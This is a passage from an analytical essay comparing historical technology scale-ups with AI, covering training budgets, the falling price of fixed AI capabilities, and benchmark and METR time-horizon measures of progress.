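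Richard Hirsh's *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) describes how this ended. Before the war, manufacturers usually built a somewhat larger turbine, watched it run for some years and then designed the next. After the war, utilities wanted bigger units sooner, and competing manufacturers designed them by extrapolation, before learning from the previous size. The largest units broke down more often than smaller ones. A utility that relied on one huge turbine also had to keep more spare capacity in case it failed, which used up much of the saving. The Ravenswood unit, nicknamed Big Allis after its maker Allis-Chalmers, broke down in the summer of 1970, when New York needed it most.

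Efficiency reached a limit at about the same time. Hotter steam makes a plant more efficient, but above about 550 to 600 °C it corroded and weakened affordable steels. Utilities tried a few hotter plants around 1960 and then returned to lower temperatures, leaving the best plants near 40% efficiency. After the oil crisis of 1973, electricity demand grew much more slowly, and utilities no longer needed so many giant units. Hirsh argues that the technology had stalled before the crisis, which mainly exposed the problem.

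Magee distinguishes technologies that give more per dollar as they get bigger from those that give more as they get smaller, which helps explain why chips escaped these limits for so long. Getting bigger runs into practical limits early (he asks his audience to imagine a wind turbine ten kilometres high), while transistors had a long way to shrink. AI training involves both, since the transistors get smaller but the clusters and power stations get bigger.

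### Three scale-ups compared

| | Accelerators | Turbines | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth factor of scale | 1.20 (collision energy) | 1.08 (unit size) | 4.4 since 2010; 5 since 2020 |
| Duration | about 60 years | 70 years | about 16 years so far |
| Growth factor of cost per machine or run | 1.14 before inflation | varied | 3.5 |
| Size relative to American GDP | Super Collider: 0.16% of one year's GDP in total | Electricity sales: about 2% in 1973 | Four companies' investment: about 2.3% in 2026 |
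| What ended it | Congress refused the cost | Breakdowns, materials, slower demand | Continuing |

The GDP figures measure different things, so they give only a sense of scale. The AI figure covers worldwide investment, including some for purposes other than AI.

The cost of particle accelerators took 40 years to rise 200-fold. The cost of an AI training run, growing 3.5-fold a year, rises that much in a little over four years. The growth of AI budgets is the most unusual part of this comparison and the part least related to technical improvement. Most of the growth in training compute since 2010 came from spending, as Epoch AI also finds.

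Growth from larger budgets is the hardest to sustain. If the four companies' investment kept growing 77% a year, it would reach about 11% of American GDP in 2029, assuming the economy grew about 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. American businesses together now invest roughly 14% of GDP in buildings, equipment and software.

### Research effort

Splitting growth into spending and improvement makes the improvement look free, but companies pay researchers to produce it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, express this as a product:

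growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind Moore's law by dividing chip makers' research spending by the pay of skilled workers. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year, while chips improved at a roughly constant rate. By 2014, each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. Had the workforce stayed at its 1971 size, progress would have slowed, but by less than 18-fold, because in the paper's model ideas get harder to find as the technology advances, not simply as years pass. The price-performance factor of 1.4 in the flat-budget calculation depends on research budgets that keep rising.

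More research money doesn't make every field fast, however. Magee compared three industries.

| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Increase | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | $125 million | $28 billion | 224× | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 60× | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | 340× | under 1% |

Drug companies raised their spending the most, but their products improved the least. Magee concludes that spending explains little of the difference between industries, and that causation partly runs the other way, because improving products bring in revenue that pays for more research. He adds that extra researchers don't necessarily shorten the wait for test results. The comparison has only three cases, and it is much less clear how to measure the performance of drugs than of chips. Because it compares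 industries, it doesn't contradict Bloom and colleagues' finding that one industry needed ever more researchers to keep improving at the same pace.

Accelerator builders invested comparatively little in finding cheaper methods. According to Tigner, American high-energy physics devoted about 1% of its resources to advanced accelerator research in 1980 and a little over 3% two decades later. Chip makers spent 11 to 15% of their revenue on research, according to Magee.

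Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, apply a similar approach to AI. They start from a puzzle. The computing power available to researchers doubled about every two years, but the yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled only every ten. Their explanation uses a standard economic formula:

Y = B·K^α·L^(1−α)

Here Y is research output, K is computing power, L is the number of researchers, B is their overall productivity and α is the weight of computing power. In a competitive market, α equals the share of income that goes to capital instead of staff, which is about 0.20 for American research organisations. If L and B stay constant, output grows at a fifth of the rate of computing power, so if computing power doubles every two years, output doubles every ten.

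The match is less exact than it looks, because the number of researchers (L), which has a weight of 0.8, also grew. AI benchmarks improved faster as well. Douglas and Verstyuk's combined index doubled about every 2.5 to 3 years. They suspect that AI's share of all computing power rose in those years. Nvidia's revenue, for example, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. One estimate they cite is that training compute doubled every six months in that period. If computing power for AI grew at the same rate, the formula gives a doubling of output every 2.5 years, close to what they observed.

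On this model, multiplying compute by 5 multiplies research output by only 1.38 (5^0.2). But the weight of 0.20 comes from research organisations in general, and a company that spends more on computing than on salaries would have a higher one. With a weight of 0.5, the same increase would multiply output by 2.2. AI companies also spend more on improvement than the cost of their final training runs. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most of their compute goes to research and development.

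### How far revenue can carry AI budgets

Nobody could have sold the Super Collider's discoveries, so its budget depended on Congress. Turbines paid for themselves because cheaper electricity brought in more customers, and their growth continued until engineering limits and then a lack of demand stopped it. AI companies, like turbine makers, can fund growth from sales as long as customers pay for better models.

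So far revenue has grown about as fast as the cost of training. OpenAI's finance chief told Sherwood News that its annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That is growth by a factor of at least 3.3, compared with 3.5 for training costs. By August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, according to The Business Times, and Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. The two companies' combined revenue is about a seventh of what the four large technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Revenue needn't match investment, since data centres last for years and serve many other customers, but investors are clearly paying for much of the expansion in advance.

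Bengio and colleagues consider growth at current rates technically feasible until about 2030. They warn that companies may cut investment sharply if revenue is lower than expected, and that capability gains would then depend more on algorithms.

Even strong revenue would not sustain the present growth in spending for long. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million. If that cost grew 3.5-fold a year, it would reach $10 billion, the physicists' limit for a single machine, in about two and a half years. If commercial revenue raised that limit a hundredfold, to $1 trillion, the cost would reach it less than four years later. If budgets then grew only as fast as the economy, at about 5% a year, the annual growth in effective compute would fall from 13.5-fold to about 4-fold.

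## The falling price of a fixed AI capability

AI companies' revenue has grown even though the price of matching any given older model has fallen quickly. The largest growth factors quoted for AI are estimates of this fall in price. They range from less than 2 to 900 per year, so it matters what each one measures.

### The cheapest model that reaches a score

The usual method starts with a score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI models), such as that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. A researcher then picks out each later model that reached this score at a lower price than any earlier model did. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those prices over time gives k, and with it the growth factor.

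The table applies this to GPT-3.5's score of 64.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using prices that Epoch AI collected.

| Date | Cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
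| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

Stanford University's AI Index made this price decline well known. Its 2025 edition, as Lu reports, put the decline at more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. Lu treats this period as two years and calculates 4.1 doublings a year, or an annual growth factor of 17. The first and last models came out only 22 months apart, which raises the factor to about 22. Fitting a line through all seven prices gives a factor of 16, because the first price is well above the line.

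OpenAI made the first tenfold price cut, in a little over three months. If the series starts after that cut, with GPT-3.5 Turbo's slightly higher score, it includes only the other six models in the table, and the growth factor is only 9, the slowest trend Epoch AI found on any test.

The method also doesn't count quality above the chosen score. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B got 75% on MMLU, ten points more than GPT-3.5, so buyers in October 2024 got a better model as well as a lower price.

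### How one method gives both 9 and 900

Epoch AI estimated how fast the price of reaching a given score fell on six benchmarks, using each score at which a new model had set a record. The price fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and score, with a median of 50.

Some of the spread comes from the choice of test. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply that the price of matching it fell by a factor of about 16 a year on MMLU, 40 on GPQA Diamond (a set of PhD-level science questions) and 75 on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. A cheap model can match GPT-4 in these votes well before it matches GPT-4's knowledge.

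Most of the extreme rates come from short series. The 900-fold annual fall in the price of matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond is based on four models, the fewest Epoch AI accepts, released between May and December 2024. Their prices fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 60-fold in seven months. The annual figure is an extrapolation that assumes the same pace would have continued for another five months.

The last of those four was Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft. Without it, the line would run through two slightly later models, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the growth factor would be about 150. One model with a good score for its size can therefore make the measured rate six times higher.

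When Epoch AI excluded prices from before 2024, the median rate of decline rose from a factor of 50 a year to a factor of 200. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that the decline had sped up, but warns that the fastest rates may not persist. The price fell much more slowly in the longest series in its data. Matching GPT-3's MMLU score cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $0.07 in October 2024, a fall by a factor of 10.5 a year.

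### Altman's tenfold rule

That long series fits Altman's rule of a tenfold fall every year. His own example implies a faster fall, of about 150-fold in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. In Epoch AI's price list, GPT-4o cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 when it came out. GPT-4o mini, at $0.26, was the model that cost about 150 times less, and it matched GPT-4 on the science questions but not on MMLU.

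Altman compared his tenfold fall with a Moore's law of one doubling every 18 months, which makes the k for AI five times as high. Nordhaus's cost of computation is a closer precedent than the transistor count. Its growth factor of 1.84 for 1995–2006, one of computing's best decades, gives a k of 0.61. Altman's rule gives a k of 2.30, which is 3.8 times as high, so AI is still well ahead, but by less than his comparison suggests.

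### What it costs to finish a task

The cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, and some models use far more tokens than others for the same task. If the price per token falls tenfold but the newer model uses three times as many tokens, the task gets only 3.3 times cheaper. Token use matters most for models that reason step by step, so Epoch AI left them out of its price trends.

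*The Price of Progress*, from researchers at MIT, includes them. *The Price of Progress* multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged, which gives the cost of running the whole test. It then fits

ln(cost) = a + b·ln(s/(1 − s)) − k·t

where s is the share of questions the model got right, t is time in years and a and b are constants. The middle term allows for better models costing more, so k is the rate at which cost falls at a fixed score. The fit uses models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

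| Benchmark | Growth factor | 90% interval | Prices in the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME, competition mathematics | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 | 13 |

The range of 5 to 10 a year comes from these figures. The interval for software includes factors below 1, so the data don't rule out that repairing software at a fixed standard became more expensive. The growth factors drop to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 when every model is included, not just the best-value model at each date.

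The MIT researchers give three reasons why their rates are so far below Epoch AI's: they count tokens, they include many more models, and their data start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually rapid early phase. The last reason seems inconsistent with Epoch AI's finding that prices fell faster after January 2024 than before. Counting tokens can't explain much of the gap either. Epoch AI found that, at most, it lowered the growth factor from 400 to 200.

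The difference more likely comes from the many older abilities in the MIT regression and from the data for 2025. Epoch AI's prices stop in February 2025, while the MIT data run to November. The MIT regression also averages over levels of ability whose costs fell at very different rates. The cost of reaching the highest scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A score is expensive when models first reach it, and its cost then falls quickly, but once small models can reach it there is less left to save.

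A newer estimate from Epoch AI also measures the cost of whole tasks. Luke Emberson and David Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance, using any combination of model, amount of reasoning and token limit. They found that this cost has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, slightly above the MIT range.

### The best model gets dearer

None of these growth factors applies to a customer who always buys the best model. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running each benchmark with the model that held the record rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even while the price of a fixed capability falls. If the price of a given amount of work falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much work, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

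Higher spending also accounts for part of the improvement in scores. When a regression held the cost of running the test constant, the models with the best value for money improved about half as fast on GPQA Diamond and around 15 to 20% more slowly in mathematics and software.

Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps, and users pay for those steps every time, whereas a developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less worried about rising bills. It argues that bills are rising because the tasks are longer, and that the leading models charge roughly 3% of what a person would for the longest tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. If so, the newest AI can cost more per task each year and still be cheap compared with the labour it replaces.

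### The price of the average model

Measuring how AI prices have changed overall requires an index that covers the whole market, not just the cheapest model. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds one from 21,024 posted prices and a capability scale that combines scores from 64 benchmarks.

The index uses the hedonic approach, with capability as the feature that buyers pay for:

change at constant quality = change in average price − β × change in average capability

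From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log posted price rose by 0.07 a year. The gain in capability was worth 0.58 a year at market prices, which is the yearly gain multiplied by β, the extra log price of one more unit of capability. At constant quality, the log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year. That is a price drop of about 40% a year, or a growth factor of 1.67 (95% interval 1.12 to 2.44).

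An index that tracks each model's price from month to month records a fall of only 0.07 a year, because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on the market and instead release a better one at a similar price. Official indexes missed most of the fall in the price of light for the same reason, and Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics still prices software this way.

A growth factor of 1.67 is far below even the MIT range, and averaging expensive models with cheap ones explains only part of the difference. Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level. It fell by a factor of 1.6 a year for models better than the median of January 2025, and by 2.3 for those in the top quarter. Epoch AI used nearly the same method on an earlier period and found a much faster fall. The timing within Zhu's data also suggests that the decline has slowed. The index's entire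 fall took place in 2025, in steps that coincided with new releases such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and it did not fall from January to July 2026. Seven flat months are too few to show that the fall has ended, but any rate based on data that stops in early 2025 is out of date.

The index gives every listing equal weight, however popular the model. Zhu compared this with weighting by usage for 56 models that had usage records in 2025. The growth factor was 7.0 with equal weights and 22 when models that processed more tokens counted for more. The sample is small and the intervals are wide, but the prices customers paid may well have fallen faster than the posted prices.

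Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but whether it rises or falls depends on the period measured. One version of the index rises 36% a year from April 2025, a second more than doubles in a year from September 2025, and a third falls 38% a year from March 2026. The interval around each estimate includes both a rise and a fall. Zhu had only one count of each model's tokens, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The November 2026 revision therefore withdraws the first version's per-task result. These figures don't contradict the 13-fold fall that Emberson and Roodman report, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models that estimate is based on.

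### Training on the test, and selling below cost

Benchmark questions leak into the text that developers train on, and developers who know a test can prepare a model for it. Either can let a small, cheap model match a large one's score without matching its general ability, so the measured price falls faster than the real price of that ability. Epoch AI thinks such practices have become more common since 2024, the period in which it found the steepest price declines.

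Zhu checked for leaked questions by testing whether each benchmark behaves differently for models released in different years. Six of the nine benchmarks that the check could cover did. Leaked questions would produce this result, but so could other differences between models from different years. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the estimated distances between them, which the price index depends on. The growth factor fell from 1.67 to 1.40 under Zhu's main method and from 2.4 to 1.5 under the method that had given the fastest price decline.

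Prices can also fall because sellers accept less profit. A company that cuts its price from five times its cost to 1.67 times its cost makes its service three times cheaper with no technical progress. If this happens within one year, it triples that year's growth factor. Spread over five years, it multiplies each year's factor by only 1.25. Sellers can't keep cutting their margins for long, though investors can cover losses for a while, as shareholders did for Chinese solar manufacturers.

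*The Price of Progress* tries to remove the effect of shrinking profit margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so competition should keep the price close to the cost of running it. For these models the growth factor was 4.6 on the science questions and 4.7 in mathematics, compared with 5.3 and 11.7 for all models. Shrinking margins could therefore explain little of the fall on the science questions and more than half of it in mathematics (about a third on a logarithmic scale). However, the intervals overlap, and proprietary models may simply have improved faster at mathematics.

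Dividing the open-weight figures by the improvement in chips leaves a factor of about 3.2 a year for better algorithms. But this figure is slightly off, because the hardware study found that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, a factor of 1.30, and the MIT researchers treated this as a 30% fall in cost, a factor of 1.43. Using 1.30 instead gives about 3.5 a year for algorithms, somewhat above the 2.7 that Ho and colleagues found for training.

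### How long a tenfold fall takes

In September 2026 Epoch AI published *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an article by Roodman and Lynette Bye based on the 13-fold yearly fall. Its claim can be compared with the older series using the time each price takes to fall tenfold, which is ln 10 divided by k.

| Series | Period | Growth factor | Time for a tenfold fall |
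|---|---|---|---|
| Light, in hours of work | 1800–1992 | 1.057 | 41 years |
| Solar panels | 1976–2019 | 1.14 | 18 years |
| AI, constant-quality index (Zhu) | 2025–2026 | 1.67 | 4.5 years |
| Sequencing a human genome | 2001–2022 | 1.80 | 3.9 years |
| Computation | 1995–2006 | 1.84 | 3.8 years |
| AI, cost of a test at a fixed score (*The Price of Progress*) | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 | 12 to 17 months |
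| AI, cheapest route to a fixed level (Emberson and Roodman) | since 2023 | 13 | 11 months |
| AI, price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI's median) | 2021–2025 | 50 | 7 months |

By any measure, the price of AI has fallen much faster than the prices of light and solar panels. By Zhu's index, it has fallen slightly more slowly than the prices of sequencing and computation, though that comparison depends on the measure.

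The AI measures that hold a result fixed are the fairer match for sequencing, because a sequenced genome is also a fixed result and the institute that kept the records moved to cheaper machines when they arrived. The sequencing average covers two decades, including slow years at both ends. In the fastest year, from October 2007 to October 2008, the cost of a genome fell 21-fold, from about $7.1 million to $340,000. Over the three years to October 2010, it fell by a factor of 6.3 a year. The price of matching GPT-3 fell by a factor of 10.5 a year over a period of almost the same length. In terms of k, AI was about 1.3 times as fast as sequencing at its best, a much narrower lead than the averages in the table suggest.

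### AI's learning rate

Under Wright's law, AI prices might be falling fast each year because the learning rate is high, or merely because cumulative production doubles so often. Determining which requires a figure for output, and tokens are the natural unit.

Google reports that its products and services processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later and about 1,300 trillion by October 2025. If monthly volume grew smoothly between these dates, and at the 2024–25 pace before April 2024, Google had processed about 30 trillion tokens in total by April 2024 and about 6,400 trillion by October 2025. That is a 215-fold increase, or nearly eight doublings in 18 months.

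*The Price of Progress* covers almost the same months. Its estimates of 5-fold and 10-fold price falls per year amount to 11-fold and 32-fold falls over 18 months. Spread over the doublings, these give learning rates of 27% and 36%, compared with about 24% for solar panels.

By this estimate, each doubling of cumulative production lowers the price of AI only somewhat more than that of solar panels, and the main difference is that AI's output grows much faster. The rate k at which the price falls is 12 to 18 times as high for AI as for solar panels. Faster growth in cumulative production contributes a factor of about 11 to this ratio, and the larger exponent in Wright's law contributes only 1.2 to 1.7. If production of solar panels had grown as fast as Google's token count, with their learning rate unchanged, their price would have fallen about fourfold a year.

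The estimate is fragile because nobody knows the right measure of output. Google's count covers only one company and includes tokens from services it added to existing products, such as summaries above search results. Epoch AI's *Publications*, a list of its findings, gives a much lower growth rate of 4.6-fold in a year for the capacity to run AI agents. The table shows how much the learning rate changes with the choice of output measure and price. The last column assumes that cumulative production grows as fast as capacity.

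| Price measure | Growth factor of price fall | Learning rate, Google's tokens | Learning rate, agent capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, constant-quality index | 1.67 | 9% | 21% |
| *The Price of Progress*, low end | 5 | 27% | 52% |
| *The Price of Progress*, high end | 10 | 36% | 65% |
| Emberson and Roodman | 13 | 39% | 69% |

The total of 30 trillion tokens that Google had processed by April 2024, before the series begins, is also a guess. If it were 300 trillion, cumulative output would have grown only 22-fold, and the learning rates from *The Price of Progress* would be 42% and 54%.

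A watt of solar capacity was also the same good in 2019 as in 1976, but AI models have improved. Most of the tokens in Google's count came from better models than the ones whose price is in the numerator. It is unclear how much a company's experience with a new model helps it provide an older level of ability.

Even with perfect data, it would be unclear whether growth in output lowered prices or lower prices increased output. Altman wrote in the same passage as his tenfold rule that lower prices lead to much more use. If cheaper tokens caused most of the growth in output, the calculation would measure how strongly customers respond to price rather than a learning rate.

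## Benchmark scores and task lengths as measures of progress

Most tests of AI report the percentage of tasks a model gets right, and there are several correct ways to calculate how much a percentage has improved. If a model's score rises from 50% to 75%, its success rate has grown by half, its failure rate has halved, and its odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) have tripled from 1 to 3.

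OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. The tasks are internal, but the scores have the same limits as those from public benchmarks. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The table converts each change into a yearly growth factor.

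| What is counted | 2–4 hour tasks | Growth factor | 4–8 hour tasks | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, rise | 2.0× | 3.3 | 2.7× | 5.5 |
| Failure rate, fall | 1.4× | 1.8 | 1.3× | 1.6 |
| Odds of success, rise | 2.9× | 6.0 | 3.6× | 9.0 |

Performance improved faster on the shorter tasks when measured by failure rate, but faster on the longer tasks when measured by success rate or odds. The success rate on the shorter tasks can't keep growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, because from 46% it can only rise by another factor of 2.2. An average also depends on the mix of tasks, since the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

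Benchmark developers respond to high scores by writing harder tests, but scores on the new tests can't be compared with scores on the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that this makes it impossible to draw a long-term trend line. Two measures are meant to solve this problem by putting easy and hard tests on one scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

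The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a benchmark score as the result of a contest between a model and a test. In the method of *A Rosetta Stone*, a model's expected score is

s = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores together. No model has to take every test, because models that took both an old test and a new one link the two.

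Rearranging the formula shows that the odds of success, s/(1 − s), equal exp(a(C − D)). On a given benchmark, each extra point of capability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor, whether the model starts with a score of 10% or 80%. The factor differs between benchmarks.

Epoch AI set the scale by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The yearly gain of 14 points is 9% of GPT-5's score, but it would be 28% if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 for the same two models.

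Epoch AI also reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. This comparison assumes that a point represents the same improvement at the top of the scale as at the bottom, although different tests set the spacing at each end. It doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how large a point is.

The acceleration may mean that models began to improve faster on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks at about the time developers started training them to reason step by step. It can't show that AI's usefulness began growing twice as fast. It also doesn't show that progress keeps accelerating, since the rate has stayed at 14 to 15 points a year.

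A more recent claim of acceleration concerns only Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, examined the company's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR thinks the use of AI in research caused most of the speed-up.

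METR itself gives reasons for caution, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. The result also depends partly on unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leading models, and cites two economists who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the gain. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even if the 1.9 figure is right, it describes one developer's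 rate of progress, and the best score in the industry may have risen more slowly.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures its time horizon in minutes instead of points. It pays skilled programmers and other specialists, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate where METR has no reliable timings. METR then runs each AI model six times on every task, with the tools the model needs, and checks the results for cheating.

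Next, METR fits a logistic curve that relates success to task length, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and β is how steeply success falls on longer tasks. The remaining number, h, is the 50% time horizon, because the odds are even when t equals h. Suppose h is two hours and β is 1. The model should then complete 67% of one-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones, and its 80% time horizon is half an hour. Finally, METR plots the logarithm of h against each leading model's release date. The slope of the line is k.

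The horizon describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long a model works on them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at every task of that length.

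### Doubling times and the tasks behind them

METR's 2025 paper reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks, and later estimates put the doubling time at about four months.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth factor | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 paper, since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 | 1.22 |
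| January 2026, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 | 1.29 |
| January 2026, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 | 1.93 |
| January 2026, since 2024 | 89 days | 17 | 2.84 |
| Later readings | about 4 months | 8 | 2.08 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 | 2.31 |

Part of the apparent speed-up in January came from the new tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, leaving 228. The estimated horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with the old tasks and 89 days with the new ones, equivalent to growth by a factor of 10 and 17 a year. The two doubling times are not based on exactly the same models, but METR attributes most of the changes in its estimated horizons to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

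The longest horizons are the least certain. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5, released six months earlier, had a horizon of 214 minutes in the January table. If that figure is exact, the horizon could have grown between the two models by a factor of anywhere from 2 to about 340 per year. METR also corrected an error in its curve fitting in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

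To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model can't do. When it added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Marcus replies in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the old tasks are still more than long enough to measure the 80% horizon, the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. He is right, and Naam puts that horizon at only about four hours for Mythos Preview. But using a higher success rate only postpones the problem, because the 80% horizon is growing too.

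METR released a longer set of tasks in November 2026, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. An increase from GPT-5's 214 minutes to a 40-hour week 13 months later is growth by a factor of about 9 a year, which is close to the reported trend, though the two horizons come from different sets of tasks.

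The update also includes work that calls for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So a model can have a week-long horizon on tasks with checkable answers and still fail at work that has no answer key.

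### Does a task twice as long count as twice as hard?

Task length is on a ratio scale, unlike ECI points, but a task that takes people twice as long may not be twice as hard or require twice the ability. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects human working time as a measure of their difficulty.

METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even though they would take one person a thousand hours, because many people or models could share the work. A long task in METR's sense is closer to debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes another fault.

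Even among such tasks, doubling the length a model can handle may require only a small gain in reliability. If a task has n steps, and the model gets each one right with probability q and cannot correct mistakes, it finishes half its tasks when qⁿ = 0.5. At 99% accuracy per step, n is 69, and at 99.5% it is 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon while raising accuracy by only half a percentage point. This calculation is simplified, since real agents can notice and fix their mistakes, but it shows how the same improvement can look tiny in accuracy per step and huge in task length. Ge, Bastani and Bastani, whose rival reading of METR's data appears below, cite work by Sinha and colleagues showing that even shrinking gains in accuracy per step can produce exponential growth in task length.

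The growth factor also depends on whose time METR counts. Its contractors start each task with little background, like new employees, and someone who knows the project may be much faster. If that person always took a tenth of the time, every horizon would shrink tenfold and the growth factor would stay the same. But if background knowledge helps more on long tasks, so that the experienced person's time grows only as the 0.8 power of the contractor's, then k falls by a fifth and a growth factor of 3.3 becomes 2.6. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, which makes such corrections hard to estimate.

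He also objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR acknowledges that its tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, and that a computer can score them. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes in science questions, mathematics contests and software, doubling every two to six months, or growing by a factor of 4 to 64 a year. The rapid growth isn't limited to METR's programming tasks, but these are all fields in which answers are easy to check.

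OpenAI's success rates allow a rough test on real work. Assuming midpoints of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two task groups and drawing METR's curve through the two points gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, which is growth by a factor of 5.2 a year. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 to 16 minutes, a factor of 1.6 a year. Two points are very few for a curve, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, Naam also gets an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible tasks, and nine minutes for Google. He finds that horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and that the gap is widening.

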